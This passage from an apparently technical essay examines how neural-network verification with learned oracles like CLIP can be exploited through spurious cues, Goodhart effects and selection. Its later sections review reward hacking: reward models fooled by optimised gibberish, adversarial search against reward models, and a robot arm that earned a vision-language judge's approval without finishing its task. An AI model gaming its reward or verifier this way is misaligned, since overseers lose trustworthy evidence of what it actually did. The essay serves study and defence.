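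Adding the ambulance's answers to training means the network must also get "pedestrian" right every time. Only four functions remain. Three of them are shortcuts, and they misreport red lights only when a pedestrian is present, which affects neither rule.

Their experiments follow this pattern. On one task with three yes-or-no concepts, every well-trained standard model learned a shortcut, although the training data contained all the combinations. No model did so when its design let each reported concept depend only on the matching real one. On another task, systems that had to add handwritten digits had an F1 score of 0 out of 100 for recognising the digits themselves. F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases found. The score rose to between 98 and 100 when the systems had to learn both sums and products. On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, one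 system scored 71 for its actions but only 39 for its concepts. Adding correct concepts to the training data raised the concept score to 61 and lowered the action score to 68.

These results don't transfer directly to CLIP, which learned from captions rather than from the answers to a rule. But developers can recreate the problem if they use rules to check the concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, where swapping two concepts violates none of them.

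The check that Mangal and colleagues applied to their concept scores can miss a swap between two concepts. Each of the 72 comparisons for trucks requires a relevant concept to outscore an irrelevant one. "Wheels" and "metallic" are both relevant to trucks, so if their scores were swapped in every picture, the same 72 inequalities would hold. The comparisons for other classes would expose the swap only if one of the two concepts is relevant to a class and the other is not. There is no sign that CLIP actually confuses wheels with metal, but RIVAL10's attribute labels would allow a more direct test.

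A vacuity check would also miss the swap, because the oracle still reports pedestrians and red lights, but in the wrong scenes. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) likewise distinguishes networks that satisfy a rule trivially from those that satisfy it under an unintended meaning.

### Attacks on rules about concepts

Dankworth and colleagues use rules about concepts to look for faults, not to prove their absence. They detect concepts with small linear classifiers instead of CLIP. Each classifier is attached to a hidden layer of the network under test and estimates whether a concept such as "red" or "octagonal" is present. The rules connect these estimates with the network's answer. For example, one rule requires the answer "stop sign" exactly when the picture is octagonal and red and has the stop symbol.

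Real traffic signs would be poor training data for the detectors. Only stop signs are octagonal and only stop signs have the word "STOP", so a detector meant to find one feature could rely on the other. Dankworth and colleagues broke this correlation by generating 7,227 artificial signs with shapes, colours and symbols in unusual combinations, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign.

An attack changes the pixels of a picture until the rules fail. It gives each concept and answer a value between 0 and 1, and the value of an "and" is the smallest of its parts. If "red" is 0.9 and "octagonal" is 0.6, "red and octagonal" is 0.6. The attack can then compute which pixel changes would break a rule. It may leave the answer "stop sign" in place but make the octagon undetectable. An attack on the answer alone would not search for this failure.

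To test whether such attacks help remove spurious cues, they planted one. They pasted a rectangle of 5×5 pixels onto the left side of each 64×64 picture in a German traffic-sign collection, with a different colour for each kind of sign. Networks trained on these pictures could read the colour and ignore the sign. They then retrained the networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked pictures. The table gives F1 scores, here from 0 to 1, on the original signs:

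| Training | ResNet-8 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Signs without rectangles | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Signs with rectangles | 0.296 | 0.132 |
| Retrained on attacks that break the rules | 0.881 | 0.939 |
| Retrained on ordinary attacks on the answer | 0.861 | 0.926 |
| Retrained on attacks that make the rules hold more often | 0.862 | 0.925 |

Retraining removed most of the damage, but little of the improvement came from the rules. Retraining on ordinary attacks came within two points, and for ResNet-8 the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. It is unclear whether the clean half of the training mix had rectangles. If it did not, those pictures alone may have trained the networks to rely on the signs. One small convolutional network scored 0.989 before any retraining, so not every network relied on the rectangles.

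A model can satisfy most rules and still perform poorly. Dankworth and colleagues measured rule compliance, the share of rules that hold across all pictures. The vision transformer that relied on rectangles could barely recognise a sign, yet its compliance was 87%, higher than the 83% of the transformer trained without rectangles.

Attacks can also raise or lower compliance with the rules. For the transformer trained without rectangles, pixel changes that targeted the rules lowered compliance from 83% to 27%. Changes in the opposite direction raised it to 99.7%, and the network misclassified every attacked sign. Similar changes could make an oracle property hold on a picture where the intended property fails.

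Dankworth and colleagues warn that compliance can be high just because the detectors never find the concepts. This seems to have happened with VGG-16, another network in the study. Retraining changed its hidden layers but not the detectors. The detectors' average F1 for symbols fell from 0.65 to about 0.01, yet compliance rose from 91% to 95.6%.

Detectors that never find anything would achieve almost exactly the same compliance. The rules cover eight kinds of sign, which make up 4,410 of the 12,630 pictures in the collection's standard test set. If the network labels every picture correctly and the detectors report nothing, each of those 4,410 pictures breaks one rule and the other pictures break none. Compliance is then 1 − 4,410/(8 × 12,630), or 95.6%. None of the networks reached this figure before retraining.

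Even a perfect network with perfect detectors would not score 100%, because one rule requires the answer "no entry" for every round white sign with a red border. Speed-limit signs also fit this description, so classifying one correctly breaks the rule.

### What happens when the correlation ends

An oracle doesn't need to use the same features as a person to be reliable on pictures where a spurious cue still accompanies the concept. If every stop sign on a car's route stands at a crossroads, an oracle that responds to crossroads finds all the stop signs on that route.

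But the property covers every picture in the input region, which normally includes pictures of stop signs away from crossroads. Excluding them would require defining "stop sign at a crossroads", which is as hard to write in pixels as "stop sign" and would need another oracle.

The miss rate also depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose software at a wind farm has to stop a turbine whenever a camera shows a vulture, and its oracle recognises vultures at the rates in CounterAnimal. If 95% of the birds appear against the sky and 5% in trees, the oracle misses 14.5% of them. If the operator then points the cameras at a wooded slope where half the birds sit in trees, the oracle misses 35%. The proof is still valid because neither network has changed, but the miss rate measured earlier no longer applies to the site. Anyone who cites the proof as evidence that the turbine stops for vultures has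 to measure the oracle's miss rate again under the new conditions.

Developers can prepare for this by testing the oracle on inputs where the cue and the concept don't appear together. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes such a test with unedited photographs. In the training set, each of two similar animals appears on only one background, and most of the test set reverses the pairing, so a classifier that relies on backgrounds fails badly. *SAGE* (2025) similarly defines spurious bias in CLIP by what happens when the cue no longer accompanies the concept. By measuring the miss rate separately for each background, the wind farm's operator could predict the rise to 35% before moving the cameras, though the prediction would cover only the cues that somebody had thought to test.

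Conditions can change even when the images do not. For example, the ambulance drives through the same streets as the car but follows a different rule. The proof for the car is no evidence that the oracle can tell a pedestrian from a red light, because the proof would still hold if the oracle swapped the two.

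## How training and selection exploit the oracle's errors

Goodhart's law concerns measures that somebody optimises, so it doesn't apply to a single check on a finished network that nobody has adapted to the oracle. The check doesn't change the network, and if the network's failures are unrelated to the oracle's, the oracle exposes most of them.

But after a failed check, developers usually retrain the network, try another one or rewrite the property, then run the verifier again until it succeeds. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models the simplest kind of selection pressure as a threshold, where a decision-maker keeps every option that scores at least c on some measure and discards the rest. A team that deploys only networks that pass verification applies such a threshold.

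The verification experiments with learned oracles contain little direct evidence that training or selection exploits the oracle's errors. Xie and colleagues did nothing to make their networks satisfy the properties, and Mangal and colleagues used a ResNet18 that other researchers had already trained, so neither experiment could show a network with a proved property exploiting its oracle. The reasons to expect such exploitation come from calculation, theorems about optimisation and experiments with other learned judges.

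### Where the pressure enters

Developers can train on the property directly by turning it into a penalty. A simple one for the stop-sign property is

penalty = p(sign) × (1 − p(brake)),

where p(sign) is the oracle's probability that the picture shows a stop sign and p(brake) is the driving network's probability of braking. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, the penalty is 0.63, and training raises p(brake). For a sign that the oracle misses, with p(sign) = 0.02, the penalty is at most 0.02 whatever the car does, so training hardly affects the car's response to it.

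Training can also reduce the penalty by lowering p(sign) if the oracle relies on the tested network's own embeddings, as Con_spec's mapped oracle does. Lowering p(sign) from 0.9 to 0.1 cuts the penalty to 0.07 without making the car any more likely to brake. A similar effect occurred when Dankworth and colleagues retrained their VGG-16 network on attacked pictures, although they did not use such a penalty. The network's compliance rose as its detectors stopped finding symbols.

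Another common response to a failed check is to add the counterexamples to the training set with the label "decelerate". Suppose the car ignores a random 50 of the 1,000 signs in the earlier invented set of 10,000 pictures. On average, the oracle recognises 49 of them and misses one. If retraining corrects the 49 and changes nothing else, the car ignores one sign instead of 50, which is a real improvement, even though the hidden share of its failures rises from 2% to 100%. But a network that learns to imitate the oracle may also stop braking for signs it used to recognise, and could end up ignoring all 20 that the oracle misses.

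Retraining can also teach the car to repeat the oracle's false alarms. *The Goodhart Game* (John_Maxwell, 2019) considers two classifiers with unrelated errors, one right 99% of the time and the other 99.9%. When they disagree, the more accurate one is right about ten times out of eleven. If the oracle is the less accurate one, it is therefore wrong in most disagreements. Counterexamples include only the disagreements in which the oracle reports a sign, but the oracle is wrong in the same share of them if half the pictures show signs, and in a larger share if fewer do. Developers who label every counterexample with the oracle's verdict would then add mostly wrong labels to the training data.

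A team can select among candidate networks without using the oracle as a training signal. It might train many networks from different random starting weights and deploy one that passes the oracle's check. The check removes networks whose failures it detects and keeps those whose failures it happens to miss.

Developers can also revise the captions, the predicates or the region without changing the network. Suppose a faulty network has a 2% chance of passing under any one wording of the captions. If the attempts were independent, its chance of passing under at least one of 35 wordings would be 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. Similar captions give similar scores, so the real chance would rise more slowly as developers try more wordings.

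The failed attempts weaken the inference from the oracle property to the intended one, because a team that keeps trying is more likely to end up with a formulation that hides the fault. The proof itself is unaffected, since a proof that the car brakes whenever the oracle outputs "yes" is as valid on the 35th attempt as on the first.

### When narrowing the scope becomes selection

Mangal and colleagues openly narrow the scope of their proofs by leaving out concepts that CLIP represents badly. This is sound practice if their reasons for excluding a concept concern only the oracle. If CLIP's scores for "text" are inaccurate on labelled pictures, a proof about text would mean little for any network, so leaving it out favours none of them.

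Their restriction to predicates that hold on more than 95% of the training pictures is harder to classify. They justify it by saying that such predicates are more likely to be meaningful and more likely to hold. The first reason is grounds for trusting the specification, but the second makes a proof more likely to succeed whether or not the network is sound.

They also found that violations often came from noise in the input region, so they tried tighter regions. They may well be right about the noise, but developers could give the same explanation for a counterexample that exposes a real fault. They avoid misleading readers by reporting the results for all 21 smaller boxes. If they had published results for only the three single-input boxes, ResNet18 would have appeared to satisfy every specification.

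One way to test an exclusion is to ask whether the developers would have made it even if the network had passed without it. They can make this easier to check by committing to the captions, predicates and region before running the verifier, and by reporting every attempt. The exclusion must also apply to their claim, so a proof restricted to daytime pictures supports only a claim about daytime driving.

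### Networks that judge pictures and networks that make them

A driving network that only classifies camera images cannot change the images it receives, so it can pass with faults only on images that the oracle misjudges. In the invented set, it can ignore at most 20 signs in 1,000, however hard the developers optimise it, as long as the oracle stays fixed and the images come from the same source.

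An image generator has no such limit, because it makes the pictures the oracle judges. Suppose a property requires CLIP to find a stop sign in every picture the generator makes. Pictures that fool CLIP may be extremely rare among photographs, but a generator could produce one every time. The fooling images of Freiberger and colleagues show how far such pictures can outscore natural ones.

A policy, a rule that selects an agent's actions, has less control over the image but can choose where to go and what to put in front of the camera. The rover that has to reach a traffic cone could stop at a poster of one if CLIP scores the poster above 0.4. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a real case involving a reward model, where a robot meant to grasp an object positioned itself between the object and the camera.

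Training and selection can exploit the oracle's errors without any intention to deceive. Training changes the weights in whatever direction improves the score, and selection keeps whatever passes. John_Maxwell contrasts this with adversarial examples, where somebody looks for an input that a model handles badly. Under Goodhart's law, the system selects an input because it maximises the score, and the score for that input may or may not be wrong. The attacks on CLIP therefore show that inputs with wrong scores exist, but not how often ordinary training would find them.

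### Variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation can separate a measure from its goal. Each has a counterpart with an oracle:

| Variant | How the measure and the goal separate | Example with an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score | The network that passes the most properties is partly the one most favoured by the oracle's mistakes |
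| Extremal | Selection reaches cases unlike those in which the measure worked | A generator raises a picture's score for a painting's title to 0.55, although the real paintings reach at most 0.33 |
| Causal | Somebody changes something that accompanies the goal but does not produce it | A generator adds crossroads to its pictures because the oracle associates them with stop signs |
| Adversarial | Another party with different aims acts on the measure | A supplier paid for each verified network trains its networks against the buyer's oracle |

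The regressional effect occurs with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest to correct, because one can estimate how much of a high score is error and discount it. The paper compares the regressional effect to interpolation and the extremal effect to extrapolation. Tests on ordinary photographs help with the regressional effect, but they give little warning of what CLIP does with pictures unlike any photograph.

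Causal effects arise from spurious cues. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to favour length. Optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant also count direct changes to the measure as causal, as when a teacher alters grades, which is much like rewriting captions until a proof succeeds.

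Their adversarial cases include the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras. The supplier in the table has a similar incentive. If the buyer's oracle is a public CLIP model, the supplier can find its blind spots before submitting anything.

### One thousand candidates and a pass mark

Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate networks. Ten satisfy the intended property, and all ten pass the check. The other 990 have faults, but 2% of them, about 20, pass because the oracle misses all their faults. About 30 networks pass, and roughly two thirds of them are faulty.

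The check is still useful, since it raises the share of good networks from 1% to about 34%. Most of the networks that pass are bad because so few of the candidates were good. If 900 of the 1,000 had been good, only two bad ones would have passed, or about 0.2% of all passes. A pass from the same oracle can therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on how the team produced the candidates.

Training the candidates against the oracle could also raise the share of bad networks that pass above 2%. At 20%, 198 bad networks would pass alongside the ten good ones, so 95% of the passes would be bad.

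With a simple pass mark, a larger pool doesn't change these proportions. Among 100,000 candidates of the original kind, about two thirds of the passes would still be bad. Pool size matters more if the check gives each candidate a score and the team picks the one with the highest.

### Thin and heavy tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the score as

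M = G + ξ,

where G is the true quality and ξ is the error. With an oracle, M could be the concept score of a generated picture or the margin by which a network satisfies its properties. The result of strict selection depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly larger errors become rarer.

Suppose half of the candidates have quality 1, the other half have quality 0, and the team keeps those that score above t. A good candidate needs an error above t − 1 and a bad one an error above t. The share of good candidates among those kept is therefore

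P(ξ > t − 1) / [P(ξ > t − 1) + P(ξ > t)].

The table compares three kinds of error: a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, an exponential one with P(ξ > x) = e⁻ˣ, and a power law with P(ξ > x) = 1/x² for x ≥ 1.

| Threshold t | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 69% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 50.5% |

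With normal errors, an error above 10 is so much rarer than one above 9 that almost every candidate kept is good. With power-law errors, an error above 100 is almost as common as one above 99, so quality makes hardly any difference and the share of good candidates returns to 50%, where it was before selection. A moderate threshold works best for power-law errors.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of the power-law result. As t grows without limit,

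E[G | G + ξ ≥ t] → E[G],

so the candidates with the highest scores are on average no better than candidates picked at random. The theorem requires four conditions:

- quality and error are independent;
- quality has a finite average;
- the error is subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one huge error is usually responsible;
- large values of quality are much rarer than equally large errors, so that tᵖ · P(G > t) / P(ξ > t) approaches 0 for some p above 1.

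They also prove the opposite result for thin-tailed errors. If the error ξ is independent of quality, P(ξ > t + 1) / P(ξ > t) approaches 0 as t grows, and quality has a finite mean but no upper bound, then the expected quality of the selected candidates grows without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors are heavy-tailed, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and quality before selection. This limit is about half the candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and about 14% at 0.99. For the limit to be as low as 1%, the correlation would have to be 0.99995. An oracle can therefore agree closely with people on ordinary pictures and still be a poor way to choose the best of 1,000.

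Independence between error and quality is a strong assumption, and without it even thin-tailed errors can do harm. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Candidates within one standard deviation of average quality have errors with standard deviation 2, and all others have none. At a high enough threshold, nearly every candidate that passes has middling quality and a large error, because large errors are more common than exceptional quality.

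Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a worse case, in which heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest where quality is lowest. Strict selection then drives expected quality to its minimum, which is worse than choosing at random. But they also show that if quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, expected quality keeps rising as selection gets stricter, whatever the correlation between the two.

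CLIP's fooling images look more like the harmful case, because pictures that show none of the named things get the highest scores. CLIP's score is a cosine, which cannot exceed 1, so its errors cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score can behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range it covers. The attacks don't show whether CLIP's score behaves this way, because they measure how high a search can push the score, not how common such errors are.

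### When more solutions made the answers worse

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) describes an early experiment in which a language model wrote many solutions to each school maths problem, and the one that a second network rated most likely to be correct was submitted. The paper calls the second network a verifier, but it only estimates a probability, so it resembles an oracle more than a formal verifier. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, performance improved as the number of solutions per problem rose to about 400, then declined. The paper suggests that a larger search is more likely to find solutions that fool the verifier.

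The verifier's training labels were also imperfect, because they marked a solution as correct whenever its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was wrong. These models are long out of date, and the figure of 400 applies only to this set-up. However, choosing the highest-scoring solution from a large enough pool was enough to exploit the verifier's errors, even though Cobbe and colleagues did not train the model that wrote the solutions to raise the verifier's scores.

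### Proxies that cannot be exploited

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy, meaning a substitute for the true reward, is safe to optimise at all. Let J₁(π) be the true expected reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its expected reward under the proxy. They call the two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Adding an equal reward for the bedroom makes the proxy unhackable, even though it still gives no reward for the kitchen, because it then never ranks a worse result above a better one.

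Unhackable proxies are rare when a policy can vary continuously. If the available policies include some policy and all slight variations of it, the theorem shows that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

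For a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward almost always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this, which is that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. But the theorem doesn't show how to find such a proxy, and it isn't evidence that a particular oracle is one. The same paper also extends the first result to learned simulators, where a policy can exploit errors in the simulated world even if the reward is correct.

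These theorems concern rewards that accumulate over time, but the definition also applies to proofs. In the invented set of pictures, the check passes the network that copies the oracle and fails the perfect network, so it ranks them in the wrong order. An oracle that missed signs but never invented any would not cause this reversal, because a perfect network would always pass. But the check could still pass a network that ignores signs, so even an unhackable check would not be enough to prove the intended property.

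The definition is also strict, because a single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach either policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often optimising a proxy does harm in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states. In 19.3% of its experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the proxy was optimised harder.

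Their explanation is geometric. Suppose a robot has three hours to divide between washing dishes and sorting laundry. Each hour of dishes has a true reward of 2 and each hour of laundry 1, but the proxy swaps these values. Starting from no work, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to add two hours of laundry for each hour of dishes. One hour of dishes and two of laundry use up the time, giving a true reward of 4 and a proxy reward of 5. The robot can then raise the proxy only by replacing dishes with laundry. At three hours of laundry, the proxy has risen to 6, but the true reward has fallen to 3.

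Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping early can prevent the fall. Their rule treats the two rewards as vectors and needs an upper bound θ on the angle between them. Optimisation stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. In the example, the vectors are (2, 1) and (1, 2), so sin θ is 0.6 and the limit is 0.6 × √5, or about 1.34. The gain per unit of change is about 2.24 while the robot adds work and about 0.71 once it starts to replace dishes with laundry, so the rule stops optimisation at the true reward of 4.

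The rule prevented the fall in all the experiments, but it is conservative and reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than θ. When an oracle supplies the reward, θ would have to limit the oracle's disagreement with people over everything the policy could do, including in scenes missing from every test set.

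## The parallel with reward hacking against learned reward models

Almost all the experiments in which training exploits a learned judge involve reward models. Applying their results to a specification oracle takes an argument from analogy:

1. The judge is a network that learned from finite data.
2. It misjudges some inputs that the system under development can produce or encounter.
3. Some process, such as training or selection, favours whatever the judge approves.
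4. So the judge's approval and people's intentions come apart as that process continues.

Reward models and oracles both learn from finite data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward as a compressed version of what people want, in which many different behaviours receive the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score equally. Similarly, Con_spec's mapped oracle gives the same concept scores to any two pictures with the same embedding.

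Whether the rest of the argument holds depends on the case. A judge can have errors that no training run reaches, and doing the task properly may be the easiest way to gain its approval. Karwowski and colleagues tested small environments and found that optimising the proxy eventually lowered the true reward in only 19.3% of experiments.

### Language models and the cost of too much optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of how the actual quality of a language model's answers changes as training raises their score from a reward model. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had the gold model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3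 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself, step by step, to raise its average score. To measure how far either method had moved the answers, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence

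D = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving the answer y, π(y) is the probability after optimisation, and the average runs over answers from the optimised model. For best-of-n sampling, D is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d = √D, two formulas fitted the gold score R, counted from zero at the start:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd);
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

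The fitted values of α and β differ between the methods and between reward models. Roughly, α reflects how much optimisation improves the answers, and β how strongly further optimisation reverses the improvement. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The gold score then peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, with R = 1.25, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. With 60,000 answers, d is about 3.16 and R has fallen to about 1.16, so the chosen answers are still better than at the start but worse than with 1,400. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

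Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalising movement away from the original model had the same effect as stopping early. The reinforcement-learning formula predicts that retraining the reward model on fresh labels k times during optimisation would add βd log k to the gold score, if α and β stay the same.

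These were GPT-3 models, so the numbers are dated. Using a gold model in place of human judgement also limits the result. The gold model and its imitators had the same architecture, so they may have shared errors that the experiment couldn't detect. The experiment also didn't measure any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

The substitution would suit verification, though. A team could train a small oracle on a large oracle's verdicts, train driving networks to satisfy the small oracle's property, and count the violations that the large oracle detects. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Mangal and colleagues ran such an experiment, so nobody can estimate α and β for an oracle.

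### High scores for meaningless text

A reward model can make much worse errors than slightly preferring long answers. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked a reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of such models. They had a language model write answers, then used a fixed rule to replace each token (a numbered piece of text) with another, which turned the answers into nonsense. The reward model scored the nonsense, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to raise that score. The attack used only the reward model's scores, not its weights.

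One version of the rule read the token numbers with another model's vocabulary, and another shuffled the vocabulary at random. Zhang and colleagues compared the results with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts:

| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| After training, other vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% |
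| After training, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% |

The high-scoring texts consist of repeated fragments of code and scraps of several languages. Their scores depend on very specific patterns. When Zhang and colleagues cut the texts made with the other vocabulary from 2,048 tokens to 1,792, the average score fell from above 30 to about 7.

The comparison with random tokens matters most for the analogy. The reward model correctly gave low scores to unselected nonsense, and before training, only about 1% of the texts with the shuffled vocabulary outscored GPT-5's answers. The errors already existed, but it took optimisation to find them. A test on ordinary answers, such as the one in which this reward model came first, does not reveal them. A test of an oracle on 3,000 ordinary photographs has the same limitation.

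This attack had complete freedom over the text. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, compared a deliberate search for errors with ordinary training that merely went on too long. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. If R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ the score from the other, and T the average R₁ of normal answers to the same prompt, then the attacking model's own reward is

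- R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above T;
- R₁ − C otherwise.

The constant C is large enough that falling short of T is always worse than reaching it. The weight λ is usually above 1, so the attacking model gains most from answers that the second reward model scores very low.

For the comparison, they trained a language model on the target's score for three times as many steps as gave the best results. Four people then judged 50 pairs of answers for each method. The figures show how often they preferred the answer to which the target had given the lower score:

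| Reward model under attack | Ordinary training, continued too long | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 79% |

Prolonged training therefore produced answers that exploited the reward models much less often than a search designed to find such answers. The answers from training were often still good and differed mainly in minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM found a different weakness in each target. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation. The attacks on Skywork transferred weakly to other reward models, and attacks on either of the two Nemotron models did not transfer to the other. In Huang and colleagues' work, by contrast, a single pattern misled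 many CLIP-like encoders.

Bukharin and colleagues also had other language models judge the attacks. Llama 405B judged the attack successful in 99% of cases for Skywork and 82% for Nemotron 340B, but in only 24% for Llama-Nemotron, compared with 83% when people judged. Llama-Nemotron is itself a version of Llama, so the judge and the target may share errors. If so, the judge has the same problem as an oracle that shares errors with the network under test. Adv-RM similarly misses any bad answer that both reward models score highly.

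Adding about 1,000 of the attacks to the training data, each paired with a better answer, made the reward models harder to exploit. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and language models could train on the new reward scores for two to three times as many steps before their answers got worse. The procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary training. The improvement was barely visible on a standard test, the original RewardBench, where the score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0.

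### CLIP as a reward for robots

Vision is a closer comparison, because some researchers have used CLIP itself as the reward. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot this way in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). At each moment, the simulator draws a picture of the robot, and the reward is the picture's concept score for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

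The robot learned five of eight poses, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position, with a 100% success rate. It managed "hands on hips" 64% of the time and never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may make it impossible to balance on one leg. One of them judged the attempts, counting each as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time.

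The robot learned to kneel in every trial with the largest public CLIP model and in none with three smaller ones, even though the agreement between CLIP's scores and human labels improved smoothly with model size. A steady improvement in a reward model's accuracy can therefore produce a sudden change in what training on its score achieves. Success also depended on how realistic the images were. The robot knelt successfully in 36% of attempts with the simulator's original colours, 91% with more realistic colours, and 100% when the camera angle was improved as well.

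Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, used a pass-or-fail reward that works much like an oracle's verdict. They compared each picture with a list of captions l, one for each possible goal, and computed for the current goal g

p = exp(cos(φ(x), t_g)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(φ(x), t_l)/τ),

where φ(x) is the picture's embedding, t_l is the embedding of caption l, the sum runs over the whole list and τ is a small constant. The reward was 1 if p exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. A small τ turns slight differences into near certainty. With τ = 0.01, the scores of 0.29, 0.24 and 0.18 for the stop sign in plain view give "stop sign" a probability of about 99%.

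The agents had to find, lift and place objects in a simulated house and open apps on a simulated phone. CLIP's reward was consistently higher or lower than the true reward, but the two rose together, and Baumli and colleagues saw no case in which the true reward fell while CLIP's kept rising. They trained with models of 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the larger ones again gave better rewards. The wording of the goal also affected the results. "Screenshot of [the app] on Android" worked better than "Open [the app]", perhaps because captions describe pictures and seldom give instructions.

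This is evidence against a strong form of the analogy, since training on a CLIP score need not exploit it. However, Baumli and colleagues limit their finding to the amount of training they did, and Rocamonde and colleagues leave the effect of stronger optimisation to later work. Larger models probably make fewer errors on the pictures a robot can produce, but remain just as easy to fool for an attacker who can set every pixel. That would explain why size helped here even though encoders of every size fell to 0.0% accuracy under the pixel attacks. A humanoid robot can change only its pose, so it cannot produce the tiny pixel patterns those attacks rely on.

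### A robot that earned its reward without finishing

A newer experiment did find severe reward hacking. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, watched a video of each attempt and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the task complete and 0 otherwise. The reward rose during training, but the robot did not complete the task in any of five runs.

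The model often marked the task as complete too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the object. Training reinforced whatever had led to that result, so the robot learned to get that far and stop. An unfinished assembly can look much like a finished one, whereas a phone showing the wrong app looks quite different from one showing the right app. This may be why Baumli and colleagues saw no such failure, though nobody has compared the tasks directly.

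Gumbsch and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting the instruction that tells the model what to look for. A second model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that gave better verdicts on a few recorded demonstrations. In a task where the arm moves a can, the original instruction led the model to approve 26.1% of the unfinished clips and all the finished ones. With the new instruction, it approved none of the unfinished clips but only 68.8% of the finished ones. These rates come from the same three demonstrations that guided the rewriting, so they may overstate the improvement. The robots nevertheless learned better with the new instructions. A real arm trained this way to put a lid on a pot succeeded about as often as one trained with a hand-written success test.

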